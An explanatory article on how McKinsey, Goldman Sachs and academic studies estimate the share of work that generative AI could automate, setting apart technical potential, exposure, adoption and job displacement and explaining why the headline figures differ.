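# Estimates of the share of work time that generative AI could automate

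## What does it mean to say that a share of work time could be automated?

Generative AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, produces text, code, images or other content. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and consultants have estimated how much of people's current work such systems could do, usually as a percentage of working time or of jobs.

The most widely repeated estimates, published in 2023 by the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the consulting firm McKinsey, do not all measure the same thing. In March, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States and Europe, and that it exposed the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. In June, McKinsey estimated in *The economic potential of generative AI* that generative AI and other existing technologies could automate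 activities that take 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. A month later, Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023) projected in McKinsey's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* that automation could take over up to 30 percent of US work hours by 2030.

| Source | Figure | Unit | Place | Technology | Potential or projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 60 to 70 percent | Working time | Worldwide | Generative AI and other existing technology | Potential, no date |
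| Ellingrud and colleagues, McKinsey | 30 percent by 2030 | Hours currently worked | US | All automation, including generative AI | Projection |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | Two-thirds | Jobs with at least some exposure | US and Europe | Generative AI | Potential, no date |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | 25 to 50 percent | Workload within most of the exposed occupations | US | Generative AI | Potential, no date |
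| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | One quarter | All current work | US and Europe | Generative AI | Potential, no date |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | 300 million | Full-time equivalents | Worldwide | Generative AI | Potential, no date |

The phrase "up to 30 percent" is misleading because the figure, 29.5 percent before rounding, is the midpoint of a range from 3.7 to 55.3 percent. Most of it doesn't depend on generative AI, since Ellingrud and colleagues estimated 21.5 percent without it. McKinsey (2024) later gave a figure of 27 percent for Europe alongside the American one. Goldman Sachs applies its two-thirds figure to jobs in the summary but to occupations in the underlying analysis. The two shares can differ because some occupations employ far more people than others.

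### The recipe

McKinsey and Goldman Sachs both start from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do and what abilities the work requires. Labour market analysts supplied the original entries, and surveys of workers and experts have updated them since (Frey and Osborne, 2013, *The Future of Employment*). A recent version lists 1,016 occupations, 18,796 tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*). Each task belongs to one occupation, but several occupations can share a work activity. Software developers, for instance, have 17 tasks, including modifying existing software to fix errors. McKinsey uses about 2,100 detailed activities, and Goldman Sachs uses 39 broad ones.

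The analyst then judges which activities a machine could do. O\*NET is no help with that, because nobody gathered its data to measure automation. Next the analyst gives each activity a weight within its occupation, and finally adds up the occupations according to how many people work in them. With hours as the weights, the sum is:

automatable share = total of (workers × automatable hours per worker) ÷ total of (workers × all hours per worker)

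A hypothetical accounts clerk works 40 hours a week. She spends 9 hours entering and checking invoices, 6 drafting routine emails, 8 settling disputes with suppliers by phone, 7 in meetings, and 10 handling post, paper files and deliveries. If an analyst judges that existing software could do only the first two tasks, then 15 of her 40 hours, or 37.5 percent of her work time, could be automated.

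Suppose a small town's workers are 100 such clerks and 50 window cleaners, who also work 40 hours a week but do nothing that software could do. Together they work 6,000 hours a week, of which 1,500 are automatable, so the town-wide share is 25 percent. Two-thirds of the town's jobs have some exposure, and each exposed job could lose 37.5 percent of its workload. The automatable hours equal 37.5 full-time equivalents. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, which may be spread over parts of many people's jobs.

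The town example has the same four kinds of figures as the Goldman Sachs estimate. Software could do between 25 and 50 percent of the work in each of two-thirds of the town's jobs, which adds up to a quarter of all work and can also be expressed as a number of full-time jobs. All four figures describe a single estimate, and software could not do any resident's whole job. The Goldman Sachs figure of 300 million full-time jobs is the same kind of count for the whole world, where Hatzius and colleagues put the automatable share lower, at 18 percent.

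The meaning of an estimated share depends on how activities are weighted. O\*NET's main ratings measure how important an activity is and what level of ability it requires, not how many hours it takes. McKinsey reports shares of working time. Goldman Sachs weights activities by importance and complexity, so its "quarter of work" is not strictly a quarter of working hours.

### Potential, exposure, adoption, displacement

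The clerk's 37.5 percent is a technical automation potential, which is the share of working time spent on activities that existing technology could in theory perform, regardless of what the technology costs or whether anyone uses it.

Exposure is a looser measure. It is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or greatly speed up, and each study sets its own threshold for how large the speedup must be. Suppose software could halve the time the clerk spends on supplier disputes by finding the right paperwork faster. A study that sets its threshold at half would count all 8 hours she spends on disputes as exposed, raising her total to 23 hours out of 40, or 57.5 percent. The technical potential of her job would stay the same, because she would still have to make the calls.

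Automation adoption is the share of working time that machines have taken over, or are projected to take over, by a given date. If the clerk's employer has bought the invoice software but ignored the email tool, adoption in her job is 9 hours, or 22.5 percent. Wages, software prices, regulation and delay all affect adoption. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) gives two examples of delay: electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, which had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

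Displacement means workers losing their jobs because machines do the work, and it can't be worked out from any of the other numbers. If software takes over 1,500 hours from the town's 100 clerks, the remaining 2,500 hours would fill 62.5 full-time jobs. The employers could dismiss 37 clerks. They could also keep all 100 and have them chase late payments, or take on more business because each invoice now costs less to process.

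An analyst needs a further rule to estimate displacement from exposure. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would probably replace workers in jobs with at least half of their weighted tasks exposed, and would complement workers in jobs with 10 to 49 percent exposed. Under this rule, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. The clerk, with 37.5 percent of her weighted tasks exposed, would keep her job. The cut-off at half was chosen for convenience, though, and an occupation can shrink well before machines can do most of its work.

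Employment can also grow in an occupation exposed to AI. The number of radiologists in the US rose by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, according to the McKinsey Global Institute, even though radiology was an early example of a profession that AI seemed likely to shrink. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models to analyze images. One profession is weak evidence about others, but it is enough to show that exposure should not be read as a forecast of job losses.

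### How the definition sets the answer

The clearest case, which predates generative AI, is Frey and Osborne's study of which occupations computers and robots might take over. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, using 1 if they considered every task automatable and 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings of things machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these made up 47 percent of US employment. They gave a time frame of "perhaps a decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs machines would actually take.

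The 47 percent is the share of people who work in occupations that a model rated as probably automatable in full, not a share of work time. *Behind the headline number*, a later review of the study, finds that the study's main fault is the hand-labelling of whole occupations as fully automatable.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the Oxford probabilities but scored individual workers instead of occupations, because people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers in 21 mostly rich countries reported their own tasks. They estimated how the Oxford probabilities varied with those tasks among American workers, then used the result to score every worker. With the same 70 percent cut-off, the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47 percent to 9 percent. The average across the 21 countries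 was also 9 percent, with Korea at 6 percent and Austria at 12 percent.

Bookkeeping clerks show where the difference comes from. The Oxford model gave them a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of them can do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures are 92 percent and 4 percent.

Arntz and colleagues took their view of what technology can do from the study they were correcting, so the drop from 47 to 9 per cent does not reflect greater scepticism. Some of the drop may even be a statistical effect. Regression predictions tend to bunch towards the middle, as theirs did, which leaves fewer workers above any fixed high cut-off. The comparison shows that a "jobs at risk" figure is fragile when it depends on a cut-off and treats each occupation as one block.

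Hatzius and colleagues nevertheless chart the 47 percent beside their own 25 percent as employment exposed to automation, and describe their estimate as on the conservative side of the literature. The two figures are not comparable. In the invented town, the Oxford method would have returned two-thirds if the clerks' occupation scored above 0.7 and zero otherwise, so it could not have returned a quarter.

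Both older studies treated social skill as something machines lacked. Language models, the kind of generative AI that works with text, weakened that assumption. McKinsey raised its own estimate from half of working time to 60 to 70 percent, and attributes the rise largely to machines' better understanding of natural language. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, used a measure designed for language models. It counts a task as exposed if AI could cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. People familiar with the models' output rated O\*NET's activities and some of its tasks against this rule, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately.

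With a language model alone, about 15 percent of US tasks qualified. Including tasks that would also need software built on top of the model raised the share to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's. Most of that software did not yet exist. The human figure matches Frey and Osborne's only by coincidence. Including the extra software changes the figures for occupations even more. By the human ratings, at least half of the tasks were exposed in 2.3 percent of occupations with the model alone, 21.6 percent if tasks needing extra software counted for half, and 47.3 percent if they counted in full.

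The human raters and GPT-4 agreed more on how many tasks were exposed than on which ones. For exposure to a language model alone, people marked 15 percent of tasks and GPT-4 marked 14 percent, but their labels differed on about 19 percent of tasks, which means both marked only about 5 percent. Agreement was much better when the measure included software. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold of half "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledge that their raters did not come from a wide range of occupations and that it is unclear whether a job can be broken down into a list of tasks. Their measure also does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

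Later researchers have kept the idea but changed both the threshold and the rating method. In July 2026, Wan and colleagues compared two methods, counting a task as exposed if AI could save at least a quarter of the time. Under the first, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's update of the 2023 rating scheme, 68.7 percent of occupations had at least half of their tasks exposed. In the second, a language model acted as the worker, split each task into steps, and estimated how long each step takes now and how much time a chatbot would save. This method put the share of occupations at 46.6 percent.

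The methods give very different estimates for taking restaurant reservations. The rating scheme put the time saved at 80 to 100 percent, while the step-by-step version put it at no more than 25 percent, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems cannot update the waiting list or call people when a table becomes free. Privacy rules and closed company systems limited the estimated savings on many other tasks in the same way. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, since it still depends on a model's guesses about time and leaves out AI agents that can operate other software themselves.

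Wan and colleagues also checked their exposed tasks against published data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Of 7,159 tasks on which they expected a saving of at least a quarter, 5,681 (79.4 percent) showed little or no use. Claude is one of several widely used models, so the real gap between exposure and adoption is probably somewhat narrower.

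## How did McKinsey reach 60 to 70 percent, and 30 percent by 2030?

Both figures come from a model that McKinsey built in 2017 and updated in 2023, after generative AI had changed its view of what machines could do. McKinsey first estimated the technical automation potential, which gave the 60 to 70 percent. It then projected how quickly employers would use that potential, which gave the 30 percent by 2030 for the United States.

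### From activity titles to 63 percent

Michael Chui, one of the model's authors, said in an interview for McKinsey's website that it covers about 850 occupations in 47 countries, which together have about 80 percent of the world's workforce. Each occupation consists of 20 or 30 activities from the O\*NET list. A typical one is "communicating with others about operational plans or activities".

McKinsey's analysts described each activity by the human capabilities it requires, using a list of 18 that includes natural language understanding, logical reasoning, creativity, fine motor skills and mobility. For each capability, they gave the activity a required level on a four-level scale that includes median and top-quartile human performance. They set the levels by searching the activity titles for keywords and checking the results by hand. A title of a few words gives little evidence of how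 hard the work is, since "communicating about operational plans" can mean reading out a delivery schedule or talking a hospital ward through an emergency.

McKinsey also surveyed experts on when technology had reached, or would reach, each level of each capability. It used the spread of their answers to build an early scenario, in which capabilities arrive quickly, and a late one, in which they arrive slowly. The midpoint scenario is the average of the two.

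An activity counts as automatable only if technology meets the required level on every capability:

activity *a* is automatable in year *t* if T(*k*, *t*) ≥ R(*a*, *k*) for every capability *k*

R is the level the activity requires, and T is the level technology has reached. McKinsey then adds up the automatable hours across occupations and countries.

The accounts clerk from the earlier example spends 8 hours a week settling disputes with suppliers. Suppose this requires median language understanding, median reasoning and a top-quartile ability to sense what the other person is feeling. If machines reach the required level on the first two but not the third, none of the 8 hours count as automatable, even though software could find the paperwork and propose a settlement. The rule can also overcount, because once an activity passes, all the hours that people spend on it count, including awkward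 cases that aren't obvious from its title.

Under such a rule, progress on one capability can make many activities count as automatable at once. In 2017, McKinsey estimated that machines might understand language as well as the median person by 2027 at the earliest. Its 2023 assessment moved that date to 2023. About 40 percent of work activities need at least this level of understanding. The total automation potential rose by much less than 40 percentage points, presumably because many of those activities also need other capabilities that machines lacked.

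In McKinsey's midpoint scenario for 2023, technology could automate 63 percent of work time worldwide with generative AI and 51 percent without it. Generative AI therefore added 12 points, and older technology, such as conventional software and industrial robots, could already do the rest. The 60 to 70 percent covers both, though it is often quoted as an estimate of what generative AI alone can do.

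The 12-point rise was spread very unevenly. The potential rose from 15 to 54 percent for educators, from 16 to 49 percent for managing people and developing their talent, and by 34 points for applying expertise. It hardly changed for predictable physical work, such as running a machine on a production line. Ellingrud and colleagues reported that the overall potential in the United States rose from 44 to 62 percent. This was a larger rise than in the world as a whole, as one would expect in a country where more of the work consists of reading, writing and talking.

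These estimates depend on expert judgement, because the survey collected opinions about what machines can do rather than measuring it in workplace trials. If machines had reached median language understanding by 2023, even the fast scenario from 2017 was at least four years too slow. McKinsey notes that its early and late scenarios are closer together than in 2017, and takes this as a sign of greater confidence. But agreement among experts is weak evidence that the new range is right, since the 2017 range missed the date for language understanding, the capability that mattered most.

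### From potential to adoption

McKinsey's model includes three delays between a capability working in a laboratory and employers using it to automate work. First, someone has to build the capability into a product that performs the activity. The product then has to become cheaper than the wages of the people who do the work, which is why the model projects later automation in China, India and Mexico than in richer countries. Finally, employers need time to adopt the product, even once it would save them money.

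For this last delay, McKinsey uses the Bass diffusion model, a standard description of how new products spread:

F(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) ÷ (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

F(*t*) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product after *t* years. The number *p* measures how readily people adopt it of their own accord, and *q* measures how strongly they follow those who already have it. When *q* is much larger than *p*, the result is an S-shaped curve: a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Setting F(*t*) to one half gives the time that half of the users take to adopt:

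*t* = ln(2 + *q*/*p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*)

McKinsey's fastest adoption curve reaches 50 percent after about 5 years, and its slowest after about 16. Illustrative values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.57 produce the fast curve, and *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.18 produce the slow one. With these values, 49 percent of users would have adopted automation five years after it becomes cost-effective on the fast curve, compared with 8 percent on the slow one. Projections only a few years ahead therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

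With all three delays included, McKinsey's model projects that half of the time people spent on 2023's work activities will be automated sometime between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The 2017 model's range was 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053, so generative AI brought the central date forward by about eight years. A summary of the 2017 research in Robotics 24/7's *Harnessing Automation for a Future That Works* put the date more loosely, at 2055, give or take 20 years.

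Ellingrud and colleagues counted only activities that existed and were clearly defined when they wrote, so the phrase "2023's work activities" matters more the further ahead one looks. By 2045, people will presumably spend part of their time on activities that aren't on the list, just as some people now manage social media accounts for a living, which few did in 2000. Machines could therefore do half of the 2023 activities and still do much less than half of the work in the economy.

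McKinsey also leaves out what automation does to wages and demand. If invoice software pushed down clerks' pay, employers would have less reason to buy more of it. Cheaper invoicing could also bring in new customers, and the same firm might then need more hours of human work than before. The McKinsey Global Institute acknowledges in the 2026 edition of its work for Europe that its estimates exclude these effects. Because the effects can differ in direction, it is hard to say whether leaving them out makes the projections too high or too low.

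### The projection for 2030

The "up to 30 percent" that Ellingrud and colleagues projected for the United States is a midpoint, and the early scenario is almost twice as high.

McKinsey uses the same wording in an exhibit on New York, which refers to automation of "up to 29 percent" of the area's work hours by 2030. But the chart labels 29 percent as the midpoint scenario. Without generative AI, the figure for that scenario is 20 percent.

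Generative AI adds about 15 percentage points to the US figure for 2030 in McKinsey's fast scenario and about 1 point in its slow one. The average, 8 points, is the difference between the 29.5 percent McKinsey projected with generative AI and the 21.5 percent it projected without it. Under the slow scenario's assumptions, then, generative AI makes almost no difference to automation by 2030. News coverage tended to obscure how much generative AI adds. For example, the Fox 10 Phoenix headline *Accelerated adoption of AI could automate 30% of Americans’ work hours* attributes the whole figure to AI, although the article quotes the 21.5 percent.

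The range is so wide partly because McKinsey's early scenario combines aggressive assumptions about what machines can do, how long products take to build, when they become affordable, and how readily regulators and the public accept them. Some of these could go quickly while others go slowly, so the extremes are less likely than the range might suggest. The 29.5 percent figure is the average of the two extremes and has no probability attached, so it is not necessarily the most likely outcome.

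The 30 percent figure is not an estimate of job losses. Ellingrud and colleagues took their total for US employment from Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, which assume full employment in 2030, so their calculation could not have produced mass unemployment, however capable machines became. They modelled how the mix of jobs would change in response to automation and other forces, such as ageing and public investment. In the midpoint scenario, demand for health professionals grows by 30 percent between 2022 and 2030. Demand for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) professionals grows by 23 percent, even though generative AI changes much of what STEM professionals do. Demand falls by 13 percent in customer service and sales and by 18 percent in office support. Just under 12 million people would have to change occupation.

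Similar shares of automated hours can mean different amounts of disruption. When McKinsey added Europe in 2024, it put the share of hours only slightly below the American one and expected up to 12 million changes of occupation there too. That would be double Europe's pace before the pandemic, whereas the American number was in line with the country's earlier norm.

### Why 57 percent is not a fall

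McKinsey has since published new estimates for the United States, in November 2025, and for ten European countries, in May 2026.

| Published | Place | Technical automation potential | Adoption by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | World | About half | |
| June 2023 | World | 63 percent at the midpoint (51 without generative AI) | |
| July 2023 | US | 62 percent at the midpoint (44 without generative AI) | 29.5 percent at the midpoint (21.5 without generative AI) |
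| June 2024 | US and Europe | | 30 percent in the US, 27 in Europe |
| November 2025 | US | 57 percent late, 65 early | 27 percent at the midpoint |
| May 2026 | Ten European countries | 58 percent late | 25 percent at the midpoint, 15 in a slower scenario |

In November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute's headline estimate was that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours. This is lower than the 62 percent of 2023 mainly because it comes from the late scenario. The early scenario gives 65 percent, and the average of the two is 61 percent, one point below the comparable 2023 figure.

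The change of scenario also makes the global figure harder to interpret. In 2023, McKinsey said existing technology could automate 60 to 70 percent of work time, with a midpoint of 63. Its later reports describe that range as the early scenario. If 70 percent was the top of the range in 2023, a midpoint of 63 would put the bottom at about 56, close to the late-scenario figures that McKinsey now presents first.

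Of the 57 percent, "agents" account for 44 points and "robots" for 13. An agent here is any machine that does nonphysical work, including ordinary software, and a robot is any machine that does physical work. About 65 percent of US work hours need no physical capability, so machines could do roughly two-thirds of those hours (44 of 65) and a bit over a third of the physical ones (13 of 35). The share also varies widely by occupation. About 40 percent of jobs are in occupations where machines could do most of the work, such as accounting, legal work and driving, while 34 percent are in occupations such as nursing and firefighting, where people would still do most of it.

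The estimated potential barely changed between 2023 and 2025, even though AI models learned in that time to reason through problems in several steps and to operate other software. The method may explain part of this. Once a capability reaches the level an activity requires, further progress on it adds nothing to the total. Better writing and reasoning don't make an activity automatable if it also requires dexterity or social skills that the technology lacks, and about a third of nonphysical hours draw on social and emotional skills that McKinsey considers mostly out of reach. The expert assessments may also have lagged behind the technology. Because the method relies on judgement, it provides no built-in way to distinguish between these explanations.

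The figure may also be too high, because it includes capabilities that engineers have only demonstrated in a laboratory, and for physical work these can be very far from ready for a workplace. The McKinsey Global Institute itself reports that most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours on a charge. Advanced models that are safe around people cost $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and the price would have to fall to roughly $20,000 to $50,000 for employers to adopt them widely. Including these capabilities is legitimate in a measure that ignores cost by definition, but it makes the 13 points for robots a poor guide to the near future.

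The McKinsey Global Institute now assumes in its midpoint scenario that automation will take over about 27 percent of US work hours by 2030, ranging from 20 percent in healthcare to 31 percent in manufacturing. That is slightly less than the 29.5 percent it estimated in 2023. The wages for those hours come to about $2.9 trillion a year, and the institute attributes $1.4 trillion of that, or nearly half, to recent advances in generative AI. In the 2023 estimate, generative AI accounted for only 8 of the 29.5 percentage points. Some of the increase in its share must come from measuring in wages instead of hours, which gives more weight to well-paid office work, where generative AI is most capable. The institute did not subtract what employers would spend on buying and running the machines from the $2.9 trillion.

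The European estimate of May 2026 is 58 percent of hours in the late scenario, almost the same as the American one. Agents account for 44 points and robots for 14. Individual countries range from 54 to 64 percent, depending on their mix of industries and occupations. For adoption by 2030, the McKinsey Global Institute modelled the midpoint, at 25 percent of hours, and a slower path between the midpoint and the late scenario, at 15 percent. It valued those hours at "up to" $1.9 trillion for the midpoint and $1.1 trillion for the slower path.

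## How did Goldman Sachs reach a quarter of work, and why is that so far below McKinsey's figure?

Hatzius and colleagues estimated how much work generative AI could do without robots or other new machinery. O\*NET rates each of some 900 US occupations on 39 broad work activities. The researchers picked 13 of these as suitable for AI, based on earlier research on its probable uses. Most of the 13 are office activities, such as getting information, analyzing data, scheduling, keeping records and checking documents against rules. They left out thinking creatively, communicating with people outside the organization, and working with computers, which includes writing software.

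They then assumed that AI could manage activities only up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale, which rates the level of each activity that an occupation requires. For administrative activities, completing routine paperwork is level 2, completing a small business's tax forms is level 4, and serving as benefits director for a large computer sales firm is level 6. Finally, they assumed that AI could automate none of the work in occupations where people spend a significant share of their time outdoors or doing physical labour.

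Hatzius and colleagues describe the calculation only in words. For an occupation that passes the physical test, a reconstruction would be:

exposed share = total of (importance × difficulty) for activities among the 13 at level 4 or below ÷ total of (importance × difficulty) for all activities

"Importance- and complexity-weighted" most naturally means that the two weights are multiplied, but Goldman Sachs doesn't say so explicitly. It also doesn't say whether an activity slightly above the ceiling counts in part. The reconstruction assumes that such an activity doesn't count at all.

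An invented claims assistant at an insurance company has five activities:

| Activity | Among the 13? | Importance | Difficulty | Weight | Exposed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing information | Yes | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Performing administrative activities | Yes | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Checking compliance with standards | Yes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Resolving conflicts and negotiating | No | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
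| Communicating with people outside the organization | No | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 60 | 24 |

The exposed share is 24 ÷ 60, or 40 percent. AI that could manage level 5 would raise it to 34 ÷ 60, or 57 percent. That is the maximum, even if AI became good at negotiating or answering the phone, because those activities are not among the 13. The share also doesn't depend on time spent, so routine paperwork would count for only 8 of the 60 points even if it took up half the assistant's week.

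Hatzius and colleagues weighted occupations by employment and found that AI could automate 25 percent of work in the United States and 24 percent in the euro area. The US share was 46 percent in office and administrative support, 44 percent in legal work, 6 percent in construction and 1 percent in cleaning and grounds maintenance.

Some of the results in between are odd. Computer and mathematical occupations came out at 29 percent, below sales at 31 percent, perhaps because writing software falls under an activity that isn't among the 13. Farming, fishing and forestry came out at 28 percent, which seems inconsistent with a rule that excludes outdoor work.

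Goldman Sachs's main US results are consistent with each other. Dividing the 25 percent of work that could be automated by the two-thirds of occupations with some exposure gives an average of about 37 percent for the exposed occupations, near the middle of the 25 to 50 percent range for most of them.

### Why much stronger AI adds only two points

Hatzius and colleagues tested the estimate by changing the maximum task difficulty they assumed AI could handle. The exposed share of US work falls from 25 to 14 percent if AI is much weaker and can handle only level 2, and rises to only 27 percent if it is much stronger and can handle level 6.

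The rise is small because of the method. At level 6, AI can already do nearly everything that the 13 activities involve, so almost all of the remaining 73 percent lies in the other 26 activities or in occupations that the physical rule excludes. Lifting that rule, on the assumption that AI works with robots, raises the share to 35 percent. Goldman Sachs did not test a longer list of activities, although the choice of 13 was probably the least certain judgement in the calculation. The range from 14 to 27 percent is therefore a poor guide to how far off the estimate could be.

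Their forecast of economic growth is much more sensitive to the ceiling. In the baseline, generative AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, and with much stronger AI it adds 2.9. Hatzius and colleagues don't explain why the boost nearly doubles when exposure hardly changes. One possible reason is their rule that AI replaces workers in jobs where at least half of the weighted tasks are exposed. Office support jobs average 46 percent, so a small increase could push many of them past half.

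The fixed list may also explain why the headline number has stayed the same while AI has improved. In January, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 estimate, and his colleague Sarah Dong put the automatable share at 25 percent of all US work hours. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeated the figure in March, also as a share of hours. Unless the bank has redone the 2023 calculation with different weights, describing the figure as a share of hours is more exact than the method allows.

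### Where the 300 million comes from

Hatzius and colleagues extended their estimate from the United States and Europe to the world by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies. This lowered the share to 18 percent. In a later forecast, Goldman Sachs gave a range of 10 to 20 percent for emerging economies and kept about 25 percent for advanced ones.

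The 300 million full-time equivalents should be 18 percent of the jobs counted, which implies a base of about 1.7 billion. But the International Labour Organization estimates that world employment in 2023 was roughly 3.4 billion, and 18 percent of that would be about 600 million. Converting part-time jobs to full-time ones would shrink the base, though hardly by half. Workplace Insight's *Generative artificial intelligence set to boost GDP* described the 300 million as workers in "the world's major economies", which would fit a smaller base. Hatzius and colleagues say only that they extrapolated their estimates globally, and give no employment total.

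The figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, even if its assumptions about what AI can do are correct. It also adds up parts of jobs, so the number of jobs with some exposure would be much larger. The bank's March 2026 article blurs this distinction by referring to 300 million exposed jobs without the words "the equivalent of".

### From exposure to displacement

The 2023 productivity forecast by Hatzius and colleagues also uses their illustrative figure of 7 percent of US employment replaced, but most of the forecast boost to productivity growth doesn't depend on it. With no displacement, the boost is still 1.2 percentage points a year, because people who keep their jobs get more done.

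Goldman Sachs' later report, *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (August 2025), estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of the US workforce if employers adopt it widely, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under different assumptions. It separately calculated that 2.5 percent of US jobs would be at risk if companies' existing uses of AI at the time spread across the economy and cut employment in proportion to the efficiency gains.

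The 6 to 7 percent and the similar 7 percent of 2023 come from different calculations. Briggs and Dong assumed that AI would eventually raise labour productivity by 15 percent, then applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses. The 2023 forecast of 1.5 points a year would produce a gain of about 15 percent in a decade. If they took the 15 percent from that forecast, the reasoning is slightly circular, because a small part of the forecast came from assuming that AI would displace 7 percent of workers.

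By June 2026, the estimate had risen to about 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes the rise to a change of method. The earlier estimate used the number of people unemployed at a given time, which misses anyone who quickly finds another job or stops looking. The new one uses the flow of people out of their jobs. Each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology raises the job destruction rate by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over two years, so a 15 percent gain implies that 7.5 to 9 percent of workers are displaced. The rise therefore doesn't mean that Goldman Sachs now thinks AI can do more work.

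In October 2026, Briggs described the 9 percent as an upper figure and added a 3 percent drag on employment from slower hiring, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The 3 percent comes from a similar calculation. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* (赵), a Chinese-language account of the same research, puts the effect on the hiring rate at about 0.2 points for each 1 percent of productivity.

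Displaced workers in these estimates lose their current jobs but don't necessarily stay unemployed. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs said the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. If AI displaced 15 million workers over ten years, the number of jobs destroyed each year would rise by 1.5 million, or about 5 percent. He expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year, as long as the losses were spread out.

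Briggs's later research makes it doubtful that job losses would be spread evenly over ten years. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing and fell sharply in recessions. He also looked at 25 occupations, including photo processors, typists and travel agents, chosen because earlier technologies had hit them especially hard. Their employment fell by 25 percent on average within five years, and by an extra 4 percent for every point that national unemployment rose. Because of how he chose the occupations, that average is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But if employers wait for a downturn to automate, unemployment could rise by much more than the ten-year average suggests.

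### Comparing like with like

The familiar contrast between McKinsey's 60 to 70 percent and Goldman Sachs's 25 percent compares the whole world with the United States and Europe, and all existing technology with generative AI alone. McKinsey's midpoint figures allow a closer comparison:

| Share of work that technology could automate | US | World |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, all existing technology | 62 percent | 63 percent |
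| McKinsey, without generative AI | 44 percent | 51 percent |
| Difference | 18 points | 12 points |
| Hatzius and colleagues, generative AI | 25 percent | 18 percent |

Goldman Sachs's figure is far below McKinsey's total but above the amount that generative AI adds to that total. Goldman's estimate of what generative AI itself can do is therefore, if anything, higher than McKinsey's.

The added points probably understate generative AI's own share in McKinsey's model, because they leave out work that older technology could already do. McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* estimates that, without generative AI, technology could already automate 73 percent of the time people spend processing data, and that generative AI raises this to 90.5 percent. A language model can also do much of the work in the first 73 percent, such as pulling figures out of invoices, but the 17.5-point increase doesn't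 count it. Goldman Sachs includes processing information among its 13 activities, whether or not older software could do it.

The 18 and 12 points are not strict minimums, because some activities may need generative AI and another machine together. McKinsey's figures without generative AI also come from assessments it made before the technology's rise, so the difference may include other progress since then. Neither effect seems likely to outweigh the overlap. If so, McKinsey's model would put generative AI's own share in the United States between 18 and 62 percent, a range that includes Goldman Sachs's 25 percent.

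A good part of the gap between the totals comes from physical work. McKinsey estimates that machines could automate 73 percent of the time people spend on predictable physical work and 46 percent of the time they spend on unpredictable physical work. Generative AI adds a percentage point or less to each figure. Goldman Sachs counts mostly physical occupations as zero. This also explains why McKinsey's total is almost the same for the United States and the world, while Goldman Sachs's falls from 25 percent for the United States to 18 percent for the world. Emerging economies have more farm and factory workers, whose jobs industrial machinery can affect far more than generative AI can.

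Even without physical work, McKinsey's figure is well above Goldman Sachs's 25%. Nonphysical work made up 44 of the 57 percentage points in the McKinsey Global Institute's November 2025 estimate for the United States. The difficulty ceiling can't explain much of the remaining gap, since raising it to level 6 adds only two points. A more likely reason is that Goldman Sachs ruled out 26 of its 39 broad activities entirely, while McKinsey's much longer list let it count some kinds of communication as automatable and reject others. The two also weight activities differently, McKinsey by hours and Goldman Sachs by importance and difficulty, but it isn't clear which way this moves the result.

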